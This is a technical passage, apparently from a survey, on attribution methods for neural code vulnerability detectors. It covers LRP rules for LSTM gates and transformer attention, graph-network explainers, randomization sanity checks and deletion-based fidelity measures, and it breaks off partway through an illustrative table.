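*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, the 2017 paper that introduced this rule, gives the intuition that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by determining how much of the signal gets through. The later derivation by Arras and colleagues compares the actual product with the nearest point at which it would be zero. A sigmoid gate never quite reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged. The whole difference between the two points is therefore due to the signal. The argument is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU or no activation function, and approximate for the tanh in an ordinary LSTM.

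Other rules give half the relevance to each factor, or divide it in proportion to the numbers that enter the gate and the signal. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared all three rules on 50 tiny LSTMs that had learned to subtract one number in a sequence from another. The signal-only rule put 99.3% of the relevance on the two numbers used in the subtraction. Equal division put 42.3% there and proportional division 15.0%, so poor results for LRP on an LSTM may be due only to the gate rule. Cheng and colleagues used the signal-only rule for their LSTM vulnerability detectors and for one built on the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

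The rule has a blind spot, which a made-up detector with a single memory number can show. Reading `free` writes 1 into the memory, as evidence that the program may later use memory it has released. Reading `NULL`, in `p = NULL`, writes nothing but lowers the forget gate from 0.99 to 0.10, because clearing the pointer removes most of the danger. All other tokens leave the memory alone, and its final value is the score for "vulnerable". For `free(p); p = NULL;` the score is 0.10, and without `NULL` it would be 0.99. If the forget gate is $\sigma(4.6 - 6.8x)$, where $x$ is 1 for `NULL` and 0 otherwise, the methods give these scores:

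| Method | `free` | `NULL` |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-only rule | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | −0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.66 | −0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.10 | −0.89 |

LRP gives `NULL` no relevance, although that token accounts for nearly all of the difference between a safe and an unsafe verdict. The LRP scores still add up to the output, so they would pass a completeness check. Both gradient methods give the token a nonzero score because gradients pass through the gate.

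The subtraction test could not have exposed this problem, because Arras and colleagues deliberately left out separate tokens marking which numbers the network should use. Such a marker would act much as `NULL` does here. They reasoned that nobody knows what relevance a marker should get.

How often trained networks work this way has to be measured, and one result is reassuring. In an LSTM that classified film reviews, the negation in phrases such as "not good" had an average relevance of 2.5 for the prediction "negative", and the positive word had −1.4. The negation evidently changed the signal, in addition to any gates it changed. Arras and colleagues also propose LSTMs whose gates receive no direct input from the current token, which makes LRP's treatment of gates less of a problem. But this requires training a different network, whose scores would not explain an existing detector.

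### Residual paths, normalization and softmax in transformers

Each block of a transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the original vector also continues along the residual path. LRP treats this as an ordinary sum. If one entry of a token's vector is 4 and the attention block adds 1, 80% of that entry's relevance goes back along the residual path. Attention weights describe only how the block produced the added 1, which receives the other 20%. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà therefore include the residual path and the normalization step when they measure how much one token affects another in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022).

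Layer normalization causes a more serious failure. It subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the slope along the line from the vector to zero is almost nil. Gradient times input measures exactly this slope. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the fraction of the total relevance that remains after one such step:

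$$\frac{\sum_i R(x_i)}{\sum_i R(y_i)} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}(x)},$$

where $x$ enters the normalization, $y$ leaves it and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about one millionth remains. Individual entries can still have large positive and negative scores, but they cancel.

Attention makes the total wrong in another way, because the weights $p_{ij}$ in its average, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, depend on the tokens. Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times input then adds a term for the covariance between the tokens' vectors and the scores that the softmax turns into weights. As a result, the explanation overstates the contribution of some attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights) and understates that of others.

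They treat the attention weights and the normalizing factor as constants when computing the scores. In code, this means adding a command to stop the gradient at each of the two places, then computing gradient times input as usual. They tested the method on film reviews by starting from a text of unknown-word tokens, restoring the highest-scored words first and measuring how quickly the model recovered its prediction. The result rose from 0.847 for ordinary gradient times input to 0.908 with both changes. Holding only the normalizing factor constant gave 0.907, and holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, so nearly all of the improvement on this dataset came from the normalization change.

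Holding a transformer's attention weights constant corresponds to giving an LSTM gate no relevance, and Ali and colleagues justify it partly by the LSTM rule. Both methods ignore a token's effect on the weights or the gate. Suppose the token `unsafe` makes a model attend to `memcpy` but adds nothing to the weighted average. `unsafe` gets no relevance for this effect, even though the model would have attended to something else without it.

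### AttnLRP and the cost of passing relevance through attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance into the attention weights as well. When the weights $A$ multiply the value vectors $V$, their rule first divides the relevance among the products $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value. Relevance passes through the normalization unchanged. For the softmax, which turns scores $Z$ into weights $A$, the rule is

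$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

With scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term, because a softmax gives every token some weight even when all the scores are zero. The rule then divides the 0.24 equally between the query and key vectors that produced the score.

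On film reviews classified by LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on a deletion measure, against 1.72 for the rule with constant attention and 0.12 for gradient times input. The difference was larger on Mixtral 8x7b, which routes each token to a few of its subnetworks. There, the token with the highest AttnLRP score was in the marked answer for 96% of questions, compared with 50% for the rule with constant attention. The Mixtral result measures plausibility, since the model could have used words outside the marked answer.

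LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and halving the relevance at every product creates a new way for this to happen. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, consider the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. The relevance of each input depends on which two the network multiplies first:

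| Calculation | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

To see whether this proof about the rule matters in practice, You et al. trained a small image classifier with simplified attention without a softmax, so that they could multiply its matrices in either order. The two orders gave identical outputs, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of 0.79. In ordinary transformers, a softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order, so the experiment does not measure how inaccurate the scores are for a model like CodeBERT.

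You et al. also compared both LRP rules with occlusion on BERT. On short film reviews, the rule that treats attention as constant had a correlation of 0.52 with the occlusion scores, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But on a deletion measure for the short reviews, AttnLRP was slightly ahead, at 0.83 against 0.79. So the better rule depends partly on the test. Both comparisons used English text rather than code.

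Published implementations may also leave out parts of the network. Early LRP code for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks between them, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position. The order of two statements can decide whether a program is safe, and a method that gives no relevance to position cannot show that the model relied on that order.

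### Why a late attention weight does not refer to one token

Attention in the first layer works on vectors that each belong to one token, but later layers work on vectors that earlier layers have mixed. Suppose the first layer replaces the vector at `len` with a mix of 40% its own content and 60% the content at `buf`. If a head in the second layer then puts its full weight on the position of `len`, most of the content it receives comes from `buf`, but a heat map of that layer's attention would highlight `len`.

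*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured this mixing. In the first three layers, the original token always made the largest contribution to the vector at its own position. From the third layer on, other tokens contributed heavily, though the original token often remained recognizable from its vector even after others had contributed more. An attention weight of 0.8 on a position in layer 10 therefore applies to a vector that also carries information from other tokens, so it can't be read as a weight of 0.8 on the token at that position.

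Attention rollout is meant to correct for the mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. In the example, it would correctly assign 60% of the head's weight to `buf`. But You and colleagues object that it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, which can enlarge, cancel or transform what the attention collects.

### Message passing and over-smoothing in graph networks

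The simplest graph network updates all its nodes at once with

$$Y = AXW,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the node vectors, $A$ records which nodes are connected and $W$ holds the learned weights. After several rounds, each vector describes a neighborhood rather than a single node.

Too many rounds can make the neighborhoods indistinguishable, an effect called over-smoothing. Suppose three nodes in a line start with values of 1, 0 and 0, and each round replaces a node's value with the average of itself and its neighbors. The values become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.00, then 0.42, 0.28 and 0.17, then 0.35, 0.29 and 0.22. The gap between the two ends halves every round and is 0.004 after eight rounds. Learned weights and gates can counteract over-smoothing, but plain averaging always causes it on a connected graph.

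Over-smoothing can make node scores less specific, because late layers no longer have clearly different vectors for different parts of the program. Ganz and colleagues measured the average distance between node vectors in their three vulnerability detectors and got 1.0, 0.88 and 0.21. The lowest was for Devign, a detector for C code that had an accuracy of only 55.7% in their reimplementation.

### Scores for walks and edges

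Ordinary LRP gives each node a score without recording how its information reached the output. GNN-LRP, which Ganz and colleagues call Graph-LRP, scores walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for every round of message passing, such as a parameter, the variable that receives its value and the call that uses the variable. Starting from the output, the method passes relevance back one round at a time, keeping only the share that goes to the next node on the walk, until it reaches the input.

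The number of walks grows quickly with the number of rounds. ReVeal, another of the detectors, uses eight rounds, and its median graph has 333 nodes and 1,132 edges. If every node in that graph had the average number of outgoing edges, there would be about six million walks. Each walk needs its own backward pass, so Ganz and colleagues scored only a sample, and the results varied with the walks they drew.

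GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction. It gives every edge $e$ a mask value $m_e$ between 0 and 1, starts from random values and adjusts them by gradient descent. In outline, it minimizes

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid \text{graph with masked edges}) + \lambda \sum_e m_e,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original prediction and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping edges. The method can also mask entries of the node vectors, but Cheng and colleagues turned this off because a single entry of a word vector has no meaning of its own. The mask answers a different question from a gradient or LRP score. It finds edges that are enough for the prediction, and if either of two data-flow edges would be enough, the search may keep one and give the other a score near zero. Which one it keeps can depend on the random start.

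PGExplainer trains a separate small network to predict the masks. For each edge, this network takes the vectors of the two nodes the edge connects and outputs a mask value. Training it once on many graphs makes each new explanation quicker, and the rule it learns applies to the whole dataset.

It also makes the method vulnerable to over-smoothing. If all the node vectors were the same, the predictor would have to give every edge the same value. Ganz and colleagues blame over-smoothing for PGExplainer's weak results, but their data only partly support this. In a deletion test, PGExplainer did hardly better than random scores on Devign, where the vectors were most alike, but it did slightly worse than random on ReVeal, where they were most distinct.

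### From edges and walks to nodes

Developers need highlighted code, so studies usually convert edge and walk scores into node scores. Ganz and colleagues pass the scores to the adjacent nodes. Averaging the scores at each node instead of adding them can reverse the nodes' ranking. Suppose a function's root node has five edges with scores of 0.2 each, and a `memcpy` node has one edge with a score of 0.6. Adding ranks the root first, with 1.0 against 0.6, while averaging ranks `memcpy` first, with 0.6 against 0.2.

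Converting walk scores to node scores raises a similar problem. Summing the scores of all walks that start at a node gives that node's ordinary LRP score, but loses the information about which path the relevance took. Adding each walk's score to every node on it keeps some of that information, but favors nodes that many walks pass through.

Ganz and colleagues found this kind of pattern in practice. Several methods, including some that score nodes directly, gave most of their relevance to the root nodes of the syntax tree, but removing those nodes lowered accuracy by only 8%, 5% and 0% in the three detectors. They took this as a hint that the emphasis on the root comes from the explanation methods rather than the models. But the root may carry information that is also available elsewhere, in which case removing it would change accuracy little even if the model normally used it.

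For edge types, Ganz and colleagues instead converted node scores into edge scores, giving each edge the harmonic mean of its two nodes' scores. An edge between nodes scoring 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.18. An edge therefore ranks high only if both of its nodes score high, even if the model relied on the connection itself.

### Patterns that exist before training

Each architecture also favors certain inputs before training. These inductive biases follow from its equations and can leave recognizable patterns in a heat map.

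An LSTM with small random weights and no biases starts with all its forget gates near 0.5. A token ten steps before the end then keeps about 0.1% of its initial effect on the memory, so high scores appear mostly at the end of the code. If the network reads in both directions and joins the two final states, as some vulnerability detectors do, high scores appear at both ends, and the middle tokens of a 50-token snippet would score almost zero. Training can open the forget gates and weaken this pattern, although Ismail and colleagues also found a bias toward late steps in trained networks.

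An untrained transformer has nearly equal attention weights, so distant tokens contribute about as much as nearby ones. The exception is the token at the position used for the prediction, which contributes more because its vector also reaches the output through the residual path. In a transformer that generates code from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so early tokens have more routes to the output.

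In a graph network, the number of connections matters most. Suppose each node in the earlier line of three now adds its neighbors' values to its own, with all weights equal to 1. After two rounds, the network adds up the three results. Five walks start at each end node and seven at the middle one, so the middle node gets 41% of the credit if all three inputs are equal. In a code graph, a frequently used variable or a block with many statements has the same advantage, whether or not it is related to a vulnerability.

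A score that shows one of these patterns can still be faithful, since an untrained LSTM does depend mostly on the last few tokens. But the pattern is a problem when someone reads it as evidence of what the model learned about code. Computing the same scores on a copy of the network with random weights shows how much of the pattern was present before training.

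## Randomization tests: whether scores depend on what the model learned

Comparing a trained network with a randomly weighted copy can also test an attribution method in general. If the method gives nearly the same scores for both, the scores depend little on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed two such tests for image classifiers, one that randomizes the model's weights and another that trains the model on shuffled labels.

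### Scrambling the weights

The experimenter computes scores for a set of inputs, replaces learned weights with random numbers, computes the scores again for the same inputs and measures how similar the two sets of scores are. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient scores are $w_1$ and $w_2$, so replacing the weights changes the scores and the gradient passes the test.

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights in three ways. In the first, they scrambled all the weights at once. In the second, called cascading randomization, they scrambled the weights in stages from the output layer down and compared the scores after each stage. In the third, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They scrambled their largest model, the photograph classifier Inception v3, in 17 stages.

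Plain gradients changed, as did GradCAM, which scores image regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by GradCAM's, also hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the resulting pictures to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained model.

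The verdict on Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how they measured similarity. They used two measures of visual similarity and two versions of rank correlation, one on the scores as they stood and one on their absolute values. A made-up example with four tokens shows how far apart the two correlations can be:

| Token | Score, trained model | Score, scrambled model |
|---|---|---|
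| `memcpy` | 4 | 4 |
| `len` | −3 | 3 |
| `buf` | 2 | −2 |
| `n` | −1 | −1 |

The absolute values rank the tokens identically, so their correlation is 1, but the correlation of the signed scores is 0.2. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on Inception, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as scrambling began, while the absolute scores stayed similar and the outline of a bird remained visible through several stages. Both methods multiply a gradient term by the input, so black background pixels, whose value is zero, score zero whatever the gradient is, and the object stands out even when the gradient is noise.

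### Scrambling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network can only memorize the labels, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its attribution scores with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

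Gradient and SmoothGrad scores changed substantially. Guided backpropagation scores changed somewhat, but were still positive for most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scores changed mainly in sign, so the shape of the digit was still visible. The researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Scrambling the labels is a narrower test than scrambling the weights. A network that has memorized random labels has still learned something, such as how to tell its training examples apart, but nothing about how inputs relate to their true labels. If an attribution method gives this network and a vulnerability detector the same scores, those scores are no evidence of what the detector learned about vulnerabilities.

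### What a pass establishes

Two models that rely on different parts of an input have different true explanations, so a faithful method must give them different scores. A faithful method must therefore pass the test, provided that scrambling changed what the model relies on.

Passing a randomization test is far from enough to show that scores reflect what the model uses. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and printed the output as scores would pass. LRP would also pass on the made-up LSTM detector from the previous section, even though it gave the decisive token `NULL` a score of zero. In a scrambled copy, `NULL` would add something to the memory and receive some relevance, so the scores would change.

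A complementary test detects methods that produce random scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a check by Kindermans and colleagues that alters a model without altering its behavior, so any change in the scores counts against the method. A method that claims to describe the function a model computes should pass both tests, because its scores should change when that function changes and only then.

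### Disputes over the image results

Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes cascading randomization when signed scores are compared instead of absolute values, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The original experiments had already shown this in the signed correlations. The objection does not hold for a heat map that shows only the strength of each score, because the strengths stayed the same under randomization.

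*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images could decide the test's result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it. A correct map for a random network that responds to any bright pixel would look similar, so the similarity can't show whether the attribution method is faulty.

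Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and on the paired images it highlighted the relevant object. The evidence is mainly example pictures. A few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that the method never responds to the model, but not to show that it responds correctly in general. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

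The same problem could arise in code. A detector like VulDeePecker receives only lines related to one library call, so most irrelevant code is already gone. Trained and untrained versions might both depend on the call and its arguments, but they could differ more if they received whole functions.

Binder and colleagues started from two kinds of evaluation that gave contradictory results. Guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods in the weight test. But when they blurred the highest-scored regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how the prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that blurring produces partly implausible images, but they also found two faults in the weight test.

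The first problem is that the test favors noisy maps. They proved that one of the standard visual similarity measures is lowest, on average, for uncorrelated maps, so random maps get the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

The other fault is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the model in place, and a faithful map should change little if the model has changed little. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the grass blank before and after scrambling. Strong signals in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose every activation in one group is at least five times as large as every activation in a second group of equal size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that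 a randomly weighted unit receives a positive contribution from the strong group and an even larger one from the weak group is at most about 6%. Skip connections, which carry vectors around a layer unchanged, preserve still more. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the outputs for the 1,000 classes after scrambling a single layer were clearly correlated with the original outputs.

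Occlusion is a useful check on this argument because it measures the effect of each removal directly. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) scrambled only the last layer of a network and measured the rank correlation between old and new scores. It was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for both gradients and Integrated Gradients, and 0.49 for occlusion. Ranking these four methods by how much their scores changed would therefore put occlusion last. The problem largely disappears when the whole network is random, since *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that scores from occlusion and related methods then had almost no correlation with the originals.

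Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether scores respond to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods whose scores do respond. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) goes further in defending methods that alter the backward pass. In its theory, high-scoring pixels are those that activate many neurons, and scrambling the upper layers barely changes this pattern. This may explain how the maps can stay the same without being arbitrary. But it also implies that the maps contain little information about how the upper layers use those neurons, which is often what someone debugging a model needs to know.

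### Repairs and current use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to the test. One scrambles the network from the bottom layer up and averages the attribution scores over 50 slightly noisy copies of each input before comparing them. Averaging removes some of the noise that had made gradient methods look good, and their similarity scores rose sharply. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

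The other repair avoids comparing two maps. It scrambles the whole network and measures the relative increase in the complexity of the scores,

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the scores before and after scrambling. The complexity $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when they spread over many values and low when most fall in one bin. A positive $q$ counts in the method's favor, on the reasoning that a random model should have a less orderly explanation.

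With this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above gradient methods, reversing the 2018 result. Rankings also varied between datasets, and deliberately random scores did not always rank last. On a reliability scale with a maximum of 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. Every attribution method's scores changed somewhat under scrambling, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version. Hedström and colleagues have therefore improved the test, but not enough to make it a dependable way to choose a method.

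The entropy version also works poorly for some code models. An untrained LSTM depends almost entirely on the last few tokens, so a faithful method would give nearly all other tokens a score close to zero. Most scores would then fall in one bin, so the entropy could drop after scrambling, which would give the faithful method a negative result.

Researchers still use the original test, usually with more modest claims. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles the last three layers of an image classifier as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for at least one of the two tests alongside separate measures of faithfulness and stability. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation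 of explanations as still fragmented and difficult to calibrate. It proposes a single measure of how well explanations track a model and tries it on language, vision and tabular data.

### The evidence closest to code

No published study appears to have run the weight test on attribution scores for source-code models. Evaluations of vulnerability detectors have used other criteria. Cheng and colleagues measured how far predictions fell in deletion tests and how many vulnerable lines the explanations covered, and *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) also compares explanations with the vulnerable lines. It is therefore still unknown whether gradient or LRP scores for code depend on what the model learned.

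The closest experiment used English text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to classify short film reviews, then randomized its weights from the top layer down, ten times at each layer. They compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that doesn't multiply by the input. On images, the ordinary version's scores had stayed about twice as similar to those from the trained model as the other version's had. On text, the median similarity was close to zero for both.

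Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to summing each token's scores across its embedding dimensions, which lets positive and negative values cancel. The result is encouraging for signed token scores, but it comes from only one detailed example and averages over ten texts. Their layer-by-layer figures stop at BERT's second-lowest encoder layer and don't include a result for scrambled embeddings.

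### Choosing the untrained reference

A code model's attribution scores should be compared with those from an untrained copy that has the same architecture, tokenizer and starting distribution of weights. Random scores would be too easy to beat, because an untrained network still has structure. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) fed 300 film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and found that a simple classifier could predict the reviews' sentiment from the model's internal vectors better than chance. They recommend using such a network as the null hypothesis when testing any finding about a trained model, although they call this "a very low bar".

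The starting weights affect how an untrained network behaves. Some implementations start the forget gate's bias at 1, which puts the gate near 0.73, so an untrained LSTM keeps about 4% of a token's effect after ten steps, instead of the 0.1% it would keep with a bias of 0. The untrained reference network should use the same initialization settings as the original model, and the experimenter should create several with different random weights, because one may resemble the trained network by chance.

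Models like CodeBERT learn in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning, so they need two references: a completely random copy, and the pretrained model with an untrained classifier on top, before fine-tuning. If a vulnerability detector's scores differ from the random copy's but match the pretrained model's, they reflect what the model learned about code in general and give little evidence about vulnerabilities.

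An untrained classifier's random final layer can also reverse the sign of every score. The scores from two copies might then have correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 with the trained model's scores, which average to zero even though all three heat maps highlight the same tokens. Reporting the correlation for each copy is safer than reporting only the average.

### Pretrained embeddings

The embeddings deserve a separate test because gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP can carry their influence directly into the scores. Suppose scrambling leaves them intact and turns the gradient $g$ at each token into independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. The score of a token with embedding $e$ is $e \cdot g$, which averages zero over many scrambled copies but has a standard deviation of

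$$\sigma\,\lVert e \rVert,$$

where $\lVert e \rVert$ is the length of the embedding. If the vector for `memcpy` is three times as long as the vector for a semicolon, its scores will typically be three times as large in every scrambled copy. Heat maps that use absolute values will look alike for the same reason that the bird stayed visible. Signed scores will not, which fits the result on film reviews.

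Running the test once with the trained embeddings and once without them separates the two sources of similarity. One option for the second run is to shuffle the trained vectors among the tokens in the vocabulary. This keeps the same vector lengths overall, and every occurrence of `len` still shares one vector, but that vector no longer contains anything the model learned about `len`. A similarity that disappears after shuffling came from the embeddings. It may still reflect learning, since training can make the vectors of unimportant tokens short, but it doesn't reflect learning in the layers that combine tokens into a prediction.

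### Which layers to scramble

In an LSTM, scrambling only the final classifier leaves the memory and its gates as trained, so early tokens that had faded from memory still score low. Scrambling the recurrent layer, including the weights that control the gates, is more informative. A bidirectional LSTM has separate weights for each direction, and the experimenter has to scramble both, because otherwise one direction still processes the whole program with trained weights.

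A transformer's residual paths are skip connections, so the argument from ResNet-34 applies. Scrambling one of twelve layers does not change the vectors on the residual path or the trained weights of the other eleven layers. Scrambling all the layers, or working up from the bottom, is a clearer test. The learned scales in layer normalization should also be reset, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the corresponding values in Inception. Working from the top is less useful for attention weights because they do not depend on the classifier above them. Scrambling the classifier leaves an attention heat map unchanged, with a correlation of 1.

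In a graph network, the test can randomize the weights that compute messages, the weights that update nodes and the layer that pools nodes into a prediction. The code graph is part of the input and should stay the same. Well-connected nodes will therefore tend to score high before and after randomization, so it helps to compare nodes with similar numbers of edges. The test could also help explain why several methods assigned most of their relevance to syntax-tree roots in the detectors that Ganz and colleagues studied. If untrained copies of the detectors show the same emphasis, it comes from the architecture or the attribution method rather than from training.

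PGExplainer is itself trained, so it has to learn its edge masks again for the scrambled model. GNNExplainer, LIME and SHAP involve chance and can give different scores on two runs with the same model. The correlation between two such runs is therefore the highest that can be expected between the original model and a scrambled copy. Scores can also differ between separately trained models, but that concerns stability, not whether the scores depend on the weights.

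### Comparing scores over source tokens

Rank correlation works better for code than visual measures designed for neighboring pixels, but it should compare rankings of source tokens. If the tokenizer splits `classTypes` into pieces, the experimenter should add up the pieces' signed scores before ranking. The ranking should exclude padding, because dozens of empty positions that score zero in both models would make the models look similar.

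Punctuation can have the same effect. Suppose half the tokens in a function are brackets, commas and semicolons, and both models give all of them lower scores than any name or keyword. Even if the order within each half is unrelated between the models, the rank correlation over the whole function is about 0.75. Computing the correlation separately for punctuation and for the other tokens is more informative, because it gives about zero in each group. The agreement about punctuation may be real and is worth reporting, but the overall correlation alone would hide the complete disagreement about which names and calls matter.

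If the correlation remains high after these precautions, the method may be ignoring the weights, or the trained and untrained models may depend on similar tokens. Running occlusion on both models can help separate these explanations. If the two models' occlusion scores have a correlation of 0.2 and their LRP scores have one of 0.9, LRP is probably missing a real change. If both correlations are near 0.6, the models may depend on similar tokens. This comparison is only a guide because occlusion can also miss tokens a model uses, for example when the evidence is duplicated.

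### Shuffled labels for code

The label test takes more computation because it requires training another model. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it extremely time-consuming, since networks take a long time to fit random labels and may need special settings. For code, the experimenter would shuffle the labels "vulnerable" and "safe" among functions, or function names among bodies. They would also have to remove exact duplicates with conflicting labels, because no model can give two different answers to the same input.

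Some code models may not be able to memorize well enough for the label test. *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2021) added wrong labels to training data and found that code2vec still fitted it nearly as well as the original data, while code2seq could not fit it perfectly. The label test is therefore probably practical for code2vec. For code2seq, a difference in scores might only mean that one model had fitted its training labels and the other had not, so the experimenter would need to report the training accuracy of both.

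## Deletion tests and the problem of unnatural inputs

A randomization test can show that attribution scores depend on a model's weights, but not that the highest-scored tokens matter most to the prediction. A deletion test checks this directly. The experimenter removes the highest-scored tokens, runs the model again and measures how far its confidence in the original prediction falls. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on those tokens. But many code models were not trained on functions with missing tokens, so confidence may fall only because the input is unfamiliar.

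### Measuring the fall

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, and let $r$ be the highest-scored part of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models of English text, defined two measures that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists in 2026:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r),$$

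where $x \setminus r$ is the input without $r$. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction suffered without the highlighted tokens. A low sufficiency value is the good result, because it means that the highlighted tokens alone nearly preserved the prediction. To avoid choosing a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Studies of graph networks use the same two differences under other names. For $N$ graphs $G_i$ with highest-scored parts $S_i$, they are

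$$\text{fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \text{fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big].$$

A good explanation has a high fidelity-plus and a low fidelity-minus.

Descriptive accuracy, the usual measure for vulnerability detectors, has two definitions that run in opposite directions. Warnecke and colleagues set the $k$ highest-scored features to zero and report the score that remains for the original prediction, so lower is better. Ganz and colleagues remove the top $k$ per cent of nodes from every graph in the test set and report the loss of accuracy,

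$$\text{DA}_k = A_0 - A_k,$$

where $A_0$ is the original accuracy and $A_k$ the accuracy after removal. Here higher is better.

The accuracy version can miss large changes in a weak model's predictions. If a deletion reversed all of Devign's predictions, for example, accuracy would fall only from 55.7% to 44.3%, because reversing a wrong prediction makes it right. The measures that use probabilities would detect every reversal.

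### Why random rankings need a score too

The following probabilities are invented. Two detectors each label the same 20-token function "vulnerable" with probability 0.90, and both heat maps give their highest scores to `memcpy` and `len`.

| Input | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole function | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without `memcpy` and `len` | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Without two random tokens (average) | 0.85 | 0.35 |
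| Only `memcpy` and `len` | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Only two random tokens (average) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

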